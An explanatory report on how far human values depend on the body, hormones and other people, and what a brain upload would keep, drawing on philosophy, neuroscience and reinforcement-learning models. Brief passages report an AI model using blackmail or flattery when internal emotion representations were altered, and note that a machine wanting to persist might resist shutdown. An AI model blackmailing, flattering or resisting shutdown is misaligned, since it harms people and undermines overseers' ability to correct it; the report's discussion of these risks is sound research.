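# How far human values depend on the body, hormones and other people, and what an upload would keep

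## What it means for a value to depend on the body or on other people

Whole brain emulation, usually called uploading, is a hypothetical technology for scanning a person's brain and building a computer model of it detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Suppose a woman's upload starts up with her memories, opinions and attachments in place. She no longer gets hungry or tired, does not age or catch colds, and does not need anyone to look after her. What does she still care about? Much the same question arises for radical enhancement, which means changing a living person's abilities or bodily limits far beyond the human range, for instance by ending ageing or the need for sleep.

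Most public discussion of uploading is about consciousness and identity. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of six MIT researchers interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doubts that she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer: "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." That question is separate from whether an upload would keep her values, because a person can remain herself while coming to care about quite different things, and a copy that is not really her could share all her values.

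### Values, drives and moods

In this report, a value is something a person cares about across situations and on reflection. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are among the most widely used in cross-cultural research, similarly defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life (*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, 2023). Honesty is a value because it can matter at work, in sport and at home, but wanting a sandwich is not.

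Wanting a sandwich usually comes from a drive, a state such as hunger or thirst that pushes an animal to correct a bodily need. Drives serve homeostasis, the keeping of bodily variables within the range that sustains life. The level toward which the body regulates a variable is its setpoint. A drive includes both a need and the motivation to meet it. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* presents evidence that one group of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, encodes how far the body is from its energy setpoint, while a neighbouring group encodes the motivation to correct the difference.

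*Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* describes moods as fairly long-lasting feelings that set no clear goal and that people have without being aware of their source. An emotion such as anger, by contrast, is short and is about something.

These distinctions matter because it is easy to show that the body changes drives and moods, but much harder to show that it changes values. A woman who snaps at her husband after a bad night has not stopped loving him. Still, a low mood that lasts for years may well change what someone endorses on reflection, but showing this requires separate evidence.

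Schwartz's theory gives one reason to expect that values depend deeply on the body and on other people. It sorts values into ten broad types, among them security, benevolence, power and hedonism, and derives them all from three requirements of human life: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the requirements of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and break up the group. Schwartz (2022) adds in *Understanding values* that people pursue security, tradition, conformity and power partly to cope with anxiety, whereas benevolence and curiosity-driven values such as self-direction express motives free of anxiety. An upload with little to fear might therefore care less about security and more about exploring, but the surveys that support the theory cannot confirm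 this. They cover 210 samples in 67 countries, and every respondent had a body and lived among other people.

### How the body reaches the brain

Interoception is the brain's sensing and interpretation of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, gut activity and temperature. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* (Wang and Chang, 2023) describes nerves and blood as two major routes for this information.

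The nerve route has two main branches. Spinal sensory nerves run from the organs into the spinal cord, each entering at roughly the level of the organ it serves, and the cord passes their signals up to the brain. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs, stomach and most of the gut directly to the brainstem. Physiologists generally believe that the vagus carries signals in the normal range while the spinal nerves carry more extreme ones, including much of the pain from internal organs, though Wang and Chang note many exceptions. According to *Peptide Hormones in Appetite Regulation*, vagal signals about a meal reach the brainstem within minutes, fast enough to help end the meal.

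Blood carries nutrients, salts, dissolved gases and hormones. Hormones are chemicals released into the blood that alter distant tissues, including the brain. Most of the brain lies behind a barrier that many of the substances in blood cannot freely cross. They get in through transport systems or act at a few small regions where the barrier is incomplete. One such region senses salt and water balance and helps produce thirst, and another helps produce nausea. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, which activates hunger-promoting cells in the hypothalamus. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which strongly inhibits the same cells.

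Other people can also affect us through our hormones. Social stress can trigger the release of cortisol and adrenaline (Aizawa and Masuzaki, 2025, *Nutrient signaling and neuroendocrine pathways in brain-organ communication*), so the influence of other people is not cleanly separate from that of the body.

*Cortical circuits linking peripheral inflammation to affective states* (Jun, Tang and Favuzzi, 2026) reviews how cytokines, the signalling proteins of immune cells, excite the vagus nerve and also act on the brain from the bloodstream. In one line of rodent work, researchers injected a bacterial component and found a group of brainstem neurons whose activity was necessary and sufficient for the animals to stop eating and drinking and become lethargic. In humans, patients with chronic inflammatory or allergic disease have anxiety or depression at about 1.5 to 2 times the general rate, but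 nobody has shown that the inflammation directly causes it. Lethargy and anxiety are also changes in drive and mood, which can happen without a change in values, as when a parent too feverish to get out of bed still values their children.

Some researchers think these routes do far more than keep the body running. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) treat bodily regulation as a core mechanism of valuation that gives an organism its basic sense that an outcome is good or bad for it. They also hold that the human capacity to act on care for others is "grounded in" affective and interoceptive systems. That could mean that people need a body to learn to care, in which case an upload of someone who had already learned might still care without one, or that they need a body to go on caring, in which case it would not.

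### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose a woman spends a winter nursing a sick friend. She cooks, changes the sheets and sits up at night, and she would say that her friend's recovery matters more to her than her own sleep. Her care might depend on bodies and on other people in four ways.

A value might show *origin dependence*, meaning that it would not have formed without a body or other people but may outlast their loss. For example, a person might know what pain is because she has been in pain, and have learned to look after people because someone once looked after her.

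A woman's care for her friend might show *sustaining dependence*, in which a value fades or changes once the bodily or social input stops. Perhaps her chest tightens when her friend groans and loosens when the friend falls asleep, and these feelings, along with the friend's thanks, renew her care every day.

*Content dependence* means that the value is about bodily or mortal life and would have nothing to be about without it. Much of what she cares about that winter is fever, pain, soup and the chance that her friend will die.

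The last form is *restraint dependence*, where a person keeps behaving well because she is weak, watched or in need of others. The woman may stay because the neighbours would talk, or because she expects to need nursing herself one day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of love distinguish caring about a person for their own sake from caring about them merely as a means. If restraint is her only reason for staying, the woman cares only in the second way, although her behaviour that winter may look exactly the same.

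Now suppose the friend is still ill and the woman's circumstances change.

| Kind of dependence | She loses her body | She no longer needs anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | She goes on caring. Only a mind that never had a body would fail to start. | She goes on caring, having learned to care when she did need people. |
| Sustaining | Her care fades as the feelings that renewed it stop. | Her care fades if relying on her friend in return was part of what renewed it. |
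| Content | Little changes, because the pain and fever are her friend's. | Her care keeps its object, but any wish to repay her friend's help loses its point once she needs no help. |
| Restraint | She leaves if fear of hunger, injury or illness was keeping her there. | She leaves once nobody's help or good opinion matters to her. |

The content row concerns a change in the woman's friend, not in the woman herself. If the friend became an upload without pain or illness, the woman would have nothing left to nurse, but if she cared more broadly about the friend's happiness, she could still do plenty to help.

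Sustaining dependence and restraint dependence can both lead the woman to neglect a friend, so an observer might confuse them, but the timing should differ. A value that has lost its support would probably weaken gradually, perhaps without her noticing, which is a form of value drift. Behaviour that depended on restraint can change as soon as she realises she is safe, even if her values have not changed.

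The psychologist Gordon Allport defended something close to pure origin dependence. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of bodily tensions in infancy but then become independent of them, so that the remaining bond is "historical, not functional". In one of his examples, a mother at first looks after an unwanted child only because she fears the law and her neighbours. Through looking after the child she comes to love it, and she later stands by it even when the neighbours criticise her for doing so.

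Everyday cases like this cannot rule out a hidden reward that still sustains the motive. Behaviourists offered a rival explanation, in which an angler longs to go fishing when the weather resembles past fishing days. The motive would then still depend on present stimuli, making it a case of sustaining dependence. Allport also conceded a point to another critic, William McDougall, who asked why perfected skills such as walking do not become motives. Allport answered that only unfinished pursuits drive people, and that love, art and science last as motives because nobody completes them. If so, an upload's interests could survive the loss of their bodily origins but still die out if she had nothing left to strive for.

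Experiments on rats come closer to separating what starts care from what keeps it going. In a mother rat, oestrogen rises and progesterone falls just before birth, which helps to start maternal behaviour. Lékó, Kumari and colleagues (2021), in *Transcriptome Sequencing in the Preoptic Region of Rat Dams Reveals a Role*, explain that stimulation from the pups then maintains the behaviour, even though levels of these hormones drop. They compared six mothers that kept their litters with six whose pups they had removed at birth. Ten days later, the mothers without litters retrieved no pups, although they had gone through the same hormonal changes in pregnancy. Li (2024), in *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, reviews studies in which just a few hours with pups after birth left mothers more responsive when researchers tested them weeks later. Males and virgin females, which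 normally avoid pups, begin to care for them after about a week or less of continuous exposure, without the hormones of pregnancy.

In rats, hormones usually start care, but contact with pups can start it without them, and early contact helps it last. Hormones still affect care afterwards. When Lékó and colleagues blocked the receptors for male-type hormones in the brains of nursing mothers, the mothers spent 32 percent of a short test attending to pups, compared with 14 percent in the control group. Retrieving a pup is also very different from valuing a friend on reflection. The lesson for people is mainly that what causes caring can differ from what sustains it, so each has to be tested separately.

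### Three cases that are easy to confuse

An upload might consist of a brain model with no bodily input. The model would still include the brain's hunger circuits, so it would not necessarily be free of appetite, as people often imagine a mind without a stomach to be. Leptin normally inhibits the cells that drive hunger, so a faithful model with leptin set to zero might be ravenous with nothing to eat. Ghrelin, which stimulates hunger, would also be missing, so the outcome is hard to predict. Either way, if an upload never feels hungry, its makers have either altered the brain model or supplied it with the signals of a well-fed body.

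An upload's brain would need a body model, a simulation of the body and its chemistry, to supply it with signals. A good enough model could give the woman a heartbeat, an appetite and a tight chest when her friend groans, so sustaining dependence on the body would give little cause for worry. Her makers could also leave out fatigue or pain, though Alan Jasanoff, another McGovern Institute interviewee, doubts that a virtual mind could escape virtual equivalents of suffering and death. Restraint dependence would remain a worry, because a body model can make her feel tired and frail even though she is backed up, is hard to harm and does not need anyone.

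A living person with some limits removed differs from both kinds of upload because she keeps all but a few of her thousands of bodily and social inputs. Someone who has stopped ageing, for example, still has a gut, a vagus nerve, hormones and probably a family. Evidence that people change when they lose bodily signals would therefore count heavily for a brain model without a body, but much less for one with a good simulated body. For an enhanced person, it would count only where it concerned the particular signals she had lost.

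### Why it matters, and who disagrees

The kind of dependence matters for AI safety. Some people hope that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would be safer if it grew out of a human being than if engineers built it from scratch, because it would start with human values and nobody would have to specify or train them. That hope is reasonable if those values show only origin dependence, although a cruel person's values would copy just as well. With sustaining dependence, the upload could pass every test in its first week and its values could still drift over the following years. With content dependence, its values would guide it well among mortal people but poorly in a world of uploads. Restraint dependence is the worst case, because the power that makes a superintelligence useful would also remove whatever had kept the original person decent.

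There are four competing positions on which of these pictures is closest to the truth. The first is that caring begins with a living body that can fail, so a mind with nothing at stake would have no reason of its own to care about anything. The second is that values are held in the brain and would survive faithful copying. This view draws on AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a "steering subsystem" of innate drives and a "learning subsystem" that learns from the rewards those drives produce. The third, more pessimistic, is that people are decent largely because they are weak and need one another, and that someone who stopped being weak and needing others would treat them worse. The fourth and most hopeful is that people could shed their bodily limits, come to value different things as a result, and on reflection endorse what they had become.

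## The view that caring begins with a body that can fail

The philosophers and neuroscientists who hold the first position would say that if nothing can harm a being, the outcomes of its choices don't matter to it, because it goes on exactly as before whichever it picks. It might still choose one outcome over another, perhaps because an engineer gave it a rule for choosing.

On this view, caring requires a standard of better and worse. A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a standard, but its owner chose it, and the thermostat loses nothing if the room freezes. A living thing has a standard that nobody chose, because some conditions keep it alive and others kill it. If it could not die or otherwise fail, it would lose that standard. Any preferences it still had would be like the thermostat's setting, which someone could change without making the thermostat worse off.

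### Jonas on metabolism

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this argument its classic form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He had sketched its main idea in letters to his wife while serving in the Second World War. In one letter, quoted in *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism*, he called freedom a "foundational character of life as such".

Freedom in Jonas's sense begins with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, an organism keeps its form while matter passes through it. It doesn't depend on any particular piece of matter, but it needs a constant supply of new matter and dies if the supply stops. Jonas called this "needful freedom". Because an organism has to keep itself in existence and can fail to do so, he concluded that even the simplest one has a concern for its own being.

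Jonas traced desire and emotion to the same source. A plant's roots already touch what feeds it, but an animal has to travel to its food and keep wanting it along the way. He argued that movement, perception and emotion therefore evolved together.

Some of Jonas's contemporaries held that a homing torpedo has a purpose because it corrects its course towards a target. Jonas replied that the torpedo only serves the purpose of whoever fired it. An organism must stay active to exist, whereas a machine still exists when it is idle. An upload looks more like the torpedo by that test, because her makers could pause her for a year and restart her with nothing lost.

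In a creation myth by Jonas, quoted in *Darwin's Jews*, life gains a new way of existing but must be mortal in exchange. He meant this to apply to every organism, including those unaware of death, so it differs from the claim that people treasure their lives because they know they will die.

The weak point is the step from needing to caring. A bacterium dies without food, but that does not show that it cares. Jonas relied on our own experience of being alive, which is weak evidence about bacteria and weaker evidence about uploads. In *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, Marcos (2023) questions whether "freedom" is the right word for what metabolism does and objects that Jonas leaves out reproduction. That omission matters for the origin of care because a salmon that dies in spawning is not acting to stay alive.

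### Damasio on feeling

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio offers a mechanism that could connect need to caring. He defines feelings as "the expression of human flourishing or human distress", a definition that *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) applies to the question of whether robots could feel. On his account, feelings are the mental form of homeostasis. Thirst feels bad because the body is short of water, and drinking feels good because it ends the shortage.

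His somatic marker hypothesis extends this to choices that involve no immediate bodily need. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links the situation to the bodily state that followed, such as a sinking stomach. When a similar choice comes up, the brain reactivates a trace of that state, which marks the option as bad before the person has reasoned it through. A man thinking of breaking a promise might feel a slight lurch and drop the idea. If moral judgement works this way in adults, it has a sustaining dependence on the body.

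However, Damasio also proposed an "as-if body loop", in which the brain represents a bodily change that the body does not undergo. If this loop can sustain somatic markers without signals from the body, an upload without a body could keep hers. Patients who have lost bodily feedback provide some evidence on whether it can.

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building vulnerable machines: soft robots that could sense damage to themselves and would have to keep their internal states within a workable range. Engineers usually make robots tough and give them goals from outside. According to the summary in *Need is All You Need* (2022), the proposed robots might have something like feelings to motivate them and evaluate what they do, which might help them adapt to a changing world.

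It is unclear whether such a machine would care about its own condition. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* distinguishes a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about its low battery. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, point out that a phone can send increasingly urgent reminders to charge it, yet if it runs flat, it works perfectly well once someone plugs it in. Fragility is not enough either, since a soufflé can collapse but does not care whether it does. They argue that the possibility of destruction means something only to a system that acts to prevent it.

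Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews designs for machines that monitor internal variables such as energy and heat, and says that artificial systems have no existential concern. In one general formula, the machine's total reward is its task reward minus a weighted penalty for leaving its safe range. An engineer can set the weight to zero, which removes the penalty. Nobody can remove a living person's need for oxygen this way, but an upload's makers might be able to remove the upload's equivalent needs.

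### The mathematics of need

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how animals and programs learn to repeat actions that bring reward. It usually takes the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives the reward from the state of the body.

They describe the body by a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint s₁, s₂ and so on. Drive, written D, measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

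D(H) = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H stands for the body's current state, and n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from its setpoints. If an outcome, such as a meal, changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If energy is the only variable, with a setpoint of 100, n = 4 and m = 2, an animal at 60 has a deviation of 40. The fourth power of 40 is 2,560,000, and the square root of that gives a drive of 1600. A meal worth 20 brings the animal to 80, where its drive is 400, so the reward is 1600 − 400 = 1200.

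| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1600 | 400 | 1200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The reward depends on the food, the animal's need for it, and the animal's other needs. If the animal at 60 also has a thirst deviation of 40, the meal lowers its total drive from about 2263 to 1649, and the reward is only about 613. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why hunger makes animals less interested in sex.

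They also prove that, for an animal that gives less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoints. Without such discounting, the rewards along a path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so starving and then feasting would score the same as eating regularly.

Suppose the deviation can never be anything but zero. Drive is then zero before and after every action, so every action earns zero reward. An agent with no other source of reward would have no reason to prefer anything.

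Being comfortable today is not enough to produce this result. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily alcohol injection that lowered their body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days they learned to warm up in response to the cue, and the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. They were acting on a need before it arose. A rich and healthy person also has future needs to act on, because things can still go wrong for her.

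Two features of the theory weaken the link between reward and need. The brain has to estimate how much an outcome will help before the body has absorbed it, and it bases that estimate on taste and similar cues. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. So a convincing signal might reward an upload even if it needed nothing.

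Keramati and Gutkin also add a term T to explain why animals overeat very tasty food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If the deviation stays at zero, the drive terms cancel and the reward equals T. In the model, T applies only to food. If evolution also gave people rewards for play or company that don't depend on a bodily deficit, those rewards would remain even without bodily needs.

### Two restatements from 2026

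*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own components. Things are good or bad for an organism depending on whether they help or hinder this fragile process. Heylighen uses "values" for any systematic preference, so the term covers drives as well as what people care about on reflection. The process includes growth and reproduction, which fills the gap that Marcos finds in Jonas.

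An animal can't learn from a poison that kills it, so evolution supplied what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can kill it. Later selectors allow more foresight, as when someone imagines stepping into a thorn bush and walks round it. Heylighen thinks our sense of beauty and fairness also has roots in such instincts.

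This account of how values arose also gives a reason to expect them to outlast the danger. A vicarious selector works before any harm occurs, so it does not need the harm to be real. A faithful copy of the brain would include the brain's own selectors, so an upload might spit out a simulated berry that could not poison her. She would lack the selectors outside the brain, such as those of the immune system, unless her makers modelled them.

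Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, gives the idea a mathematical form in terms of valence, which is how good or bad a feeling is. Balduzzi proposes that a system feels good when its internal signals indicate that it is moving away from death, and bad when they indicate that it is moving towards death.

The first step is to measure how responsive the system is. A matrix J, called the Jacobian, records how much each of the system's actions would change if its parameters changed slightly. The logarithm of the matrix's overall size is λ = log ‖J‖. In death nothing the system does responds to anything, so ‖J‖ is zero and λ is minus infinity. Valence is the rate at which λ changes because of the internal signals u:

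v = (∂λ/∂u) · (du/dt)

In the simplest model of a body, responsiveness is proportional to E/(E + E₀), where E is the energy reserve and E₀ is a constant. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 1 to 2 increases λ by about 0.29. The same meal increases λ by only about 0.008 when the reserve is already 10, so the effect is roughly 35 times larger in the hungry body.

In one simulation, Balduzzi stopped the body from replenishing its energy reserve. Valence turned negative as energy fell when the hunger signal was working, but stayed at zero when the signal was blocked, even though energy fell just as far. Activating the signal artificially produced negative valence in a body whose reserve had not run down. Balduzzi compares the blocked signal to what happens in some people with long-standing diabetes, who no longer notice when their blood sugar is low.

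On this account, to care, a system needs both internal signals and something that runs down unless it acts. Language models fail because nothing they do affects their power supply. An upload running in a data centre would apparently fail too. Balduzzi notes that the computer running his own model is not self-sustaining, because it is powered from outside, and he applies his hypothesis to the body being modelled, not to the simulation. A simulated energy reserve could therefore run down without anyone feeling hungry. Jonas would probably agree, on the grounds that an upload with a backup isn't really at risk of dying. Balduzzi does think a robot could be self-sustaining if it had learned to recharge itself and became gradually less responsive as its charge fell, so an upload who had to keep her own hardware powered might be different.

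Balduzzi's simulations use small networks that he calls far from biology. They illustrate what follows from his definition of feeling, but they cannot show that the definition is correct.

### From concern for oneself to care for others

A creature could have a great deal at stake and still care only about itself. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to explain in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) how such a creature might come to care about others.

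On this view, a vulnerable agent does best over the long run by keeping many future options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent benefits from keeping reliable partners alive and capable. Since it controls even its own body imperfectly, it has no sharp boundary between itself and the things it depends on. Its sense of self can therefore expand to include its partners, so that helping them becomes part of looking after itself.

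Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested something close to this with simulated agents. One agent had food, and could eat it or pass it to a partner who had none. When the agent sought only its own homeostasis, it rarely shared. Letting it observe the partner's hunger made no difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

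D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They then let two agents roam a field where either could run out of energy and be unable to move until the other brought food. The agents helped each other only when their drives were coupled, even though either might need rescuing.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results as support because extending the self to include a partner produced care. But the researchers built in that extension, and shared vulnerability did not create it. The agents were simple, so more capable ones might still learn the long-run benefits of cooperation.

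The coupling formula also suggests an answer to the claim that nothing matters to a being with nothing to lose. If the agent's own drive were fixed at zero, a case that Yoshida and Man did not test, the agent would still gain from feeding a hungry partner. For a partner at 60 on the energy scale used earlier, a meal worth 20 lowers the partner's drive by 1200 and gives the agent a reward of 600. In this model, care has a point only if someone is vulnerable, but that need not be the one who cares. An upload could be such an agent if the coupling lies in her brain and does not rely on signals from her own body.

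### Interests the brain does not represent

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues separately that organs, immune systems and other parts of the body have evolved goals of their own, which the brain mostly does not represent. People had to dissect corpses to learn their own anatomy, and needed evolutionary medicine to understand what fevers and pregnancy sickness are for. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and is one of roughly 78 organs. Miller warns that an AI that served only the preferences in people's brains might neglect most of what their bodies are organised to do. He also observes that enthusiasts look forward to emulating whole brains but not whole bodies.

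Miller is right that people can be ignorant of what their bodies need. But a kidney does not care about anything on reflection, so its goals are not values in the sense used here. If the brain never represented those goals, losing them would not directly change what an upload values, though it could still change her indirectly, since immune signals affect mood and energy. And if she no longer has a kidney, nobody can neglect its interests.

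### Whether values end when need ends

Even if every human value arose from bodily need, it would not follow that values end when the need does. Allport's theory of functional autonomy is the main psychological argument against that inference.

One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who first went to sea only to earn money for food. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs a sailor's wage, but he longs for the sea more than ever.

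Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain how the sea became attractive. Keramati and Gutkin note that money satisfies no bodily need directly, but gains value because it predicts things that do. The theory explains the banker's continued longing less well. The animals in the water experiment gradually stopped pecking a key when it no longer brought water. If the banker's love of the sea depends on food, it should also fade, at least after he has sailed again a few times without being paid.

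The example is weaker evidence about uploads. The banker no longer needs the sea in order to eat, but he still gets hungry and can still drown. His case shows that a value can outlive the particular need that produced it, but it can't show that a value would survive the end of all bodily need, because no living person is free of such need. Someone could accept everything Allport says and still hold that a background of bodily need keeps all our values going.

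That would be a prediction, and an upload could prove it wrong by caring steadily for years without having any needs. But Jonas's argument can also be read as a claim about what caring means. Even if such an upload spent a century protecting other people and grieved whenever she failed, someone could still say that she does not really care because she has nothing at stake herself. No behaviour could disprove that claim, but it also doesn't predict how she will behave, which is what matters most for judging whether she is safe.

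### Language models, and stakes without goodness

Language models seem to offer a simpler counterexample, since they express care fluently without a body. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that these expressions reflect something real in the model. Researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and altering them changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery.

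Zare replies that such functional emotions do not amount to character, which also requires bodily regulation that gives the system stakes of its own, continuity that makes its emotional episodes into a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. An upload with her memories intact would plausibly have the history and the self-model, so only her stakes would be in doubt. Heylighen similarly says that language models have "acquired preferences", learned from human writing, but no inherent values. Still, the experiments with Claude suggest that a system without a metabolism can have internal states that make it behave better or worse.

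Having something at stake also doesn't make a system good. Zare acknowledges that a system could meet all three conditions and still organise itself around indefensible ends. Heylighen traces selfishness and the hunger for power to the same struggle for survival that produced values. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine that wants to persist might resist being shut down, although they suspect that a powerful machine with no stake in the world would be more dangerous. An upload's makers would face the same trade-off. A simulated body that could really fail might help to keep the upload caring about others, but it would also give her a reason to compete for resources and to fear anyone able to switch her off.

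## The view that values are held in the brain and would survive copying

People who hold the second position can accept that an upload with a backup has little to lose, but they deny that this would change what she cares about. They think a person's body shaped her values and still affects them every day, but only by acting on her brain, so a copy of her brain that received similar signals would go on caring about the same things.

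An empty stomach affects a man's temper only through his brain. When he is hungry and snaps at a waiter, hormones and nerve signals from his stomach have changed the activity of his brain cells. If something else put those cells into the same state, he would snap just as readily after a large lunch.

Suppose every part of a copy of his brain responded to its inputs as the original part does. If the copy started in the same state as the original and received the same inputs, it would go through the same sequence of states. It would then say whatever he would say about his wife or about telling lies. Brains are noisy, so the match would not be exact, but the copy should differ from him only about as much as he would differ from himself if he lived the day again. The copy would need the signals his stomach sends at every step, but they would not have to come from a stomach.

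It takes two things for granted, however: that the copy is faithful and that its inputs are suitable.

### What a faithful copy would have to include

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum says the need for a body is "not a deep obstacle" to uploading. Anyone able to copy a working brain could presumably also give it senses, a way to move and some objects to handle. He worries more about chemistry.

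Enthusiasts often propose copying the connectome, a wiring diagram of the connections between neurons. The diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons behave, as well as steroid hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such chemicals modulate every neuron and synapse and can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering the wiring. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore lack the person's motives. Mandelbaum calls thought without desire "a spinning wheel connected to nothing" and therefore doubts that such a copy would do anything.

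This is a good objection to copying only the wiring. It doesn't refute the main claim, because the receptors that respond to these chemicals are in the brain, and a more detailed copy would include them. But that copy would be much harder to produce, and its makers would also have to supply the hormones that come from glands elsewhere in the body.

### How learned ideas come to carry value

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, explains how the brain comes to hold values by dividing it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the circuits in detail. Squirrels and people have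 broadly similar learning subsystems. On Byrnes's account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek esteem because their steering subsystems reward different things.

Fear of spiders shows how the two parts work together. A small visual area in the brainstem responds to skittering movement, though it contains no concept of a spider. When it fires, the steering subsystem makes the heart race, pulls attention towards the movement and sends a negative reward signal. The cortex, separately, forms concepts of spiders, webs and the corner of the basement. Byrnes proposes that learning circuits called short-term predictors take these concepts as input and learn which ones tend to precede the innate reaction. After that, being told about a spider in the basement is enough to set off the reaction.

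Rewards also change what a person wants. The brain credits a reward to whatever idea was active just before it, and that idea then seems good in itself. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls such an idea a desire, and gives his own desires for world peace and a nap as examples. He adds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

Rewards need not come from meeting a bodily need. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons fire according to how close each note comes to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Getting a note right does not make the bird any less hungry or cold, so this reward is hard to explain if all reward is a fall in bodily need.

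Byrnes's theory also suggests a different explanation for why Allport's banker, a former sailor, still longs for the sea. Byrnes would presumably say that the sea still triggers some innate reward, perhaps awe or the pleasure of company. The banker's love of the sea would then show sustaining dependence on circuits in his brain rather than on his need for food.

That reading makes the theory hard to test. Byrnes argues that people can get a reward merely by thinking, as when someone realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. He may well be right, but then almost any lasting value can be attributed to a reward that nobody has observed. The theory will be much easier to test once researchers can say which circuits produce which rewards.

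### Compassion, step by step

Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) tries to specify one such circuit. This is difficult because the steering subsystem has no concept of friendship or illness, yet something in it has to respond when a woman hears her sick friend groan.

Byrnes thinks the brainstem has simple detectors for human faces, voices and movement. When one fires, it switches on a signal that roughly means "I am thinking of another person". Short-term predictors learn to switch on the same signal when a person only thinks of a friend in the next room.

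The signal turns her attention to her friend and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily feelings. The part of her cortex that represents bodily feeling can then settle into whatever fits her other thoughts. Since she is thinking about her friend, it settles into something like "in pain".

A predictor then passes this on in a form the steering subsystem can use. Over the years, the predictor has learned to recognise the woman's own pleasure and displeasure. Now it signals displeasure while the other-person signal is on, and the steering subsystem treats the combination as a sign that someone else is suffering.

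What she feels about it depends on two more settings, one for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and one for how important the encounter seems. Byrnes draws a circuit diagram, but a rough formula captures the idea:

reward = importance × friendship × the other person's apparent feeling

Friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If the friend's pain counts as −1, friendship as +1 and importance as 2, the woman's reward is −2, and easing the pain brings relief. If she hated the patient, friendship would be −1 and the same groan would give her +2. So the circuit that makes her kind to a friend would also make her enjoy an enemy's pain.

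Byrnes thinks that the same circuit produces the wish for approval. It fires strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. Her brain therefore learns to value not only her friend's happiness but also her friend's pleasure in her. *Social drives 1* sorts the results into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about her | The other person is thinking about her |
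|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants the friend to be happy | Approval: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes is sure of the two subsystems and the predictors, and fairly confident about the shift of attention. He describes the circuits for particular instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has since revised the paper, but he still calls it a sketch in the May 2026 version. He guesses that some of the key cells are in the hypothalamus, but doesn't know which ones. They will be hard to find in people. The neuroscientist Cornelius Gross told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in 2018 that the hypothalamus is too small to see easily on brain scans.

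If the sketch is roughly right, compassion has an origin in the body, because the predictor learned what displeasure is from the woman's own feelings. A copy of her adult brain would include the trained predictor and the steering circuits that generate pleasure and displeasure, so the predictor could keep learning whenever anything pleased or upset her. The copy could lack the stream of signals from heart and gut that normally keeps her brain's picture of bodily feeling accurate. Studies of spinal injury and similar conditions could test whether people who lose much of that stream care less about others.

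### What the cell atlases show

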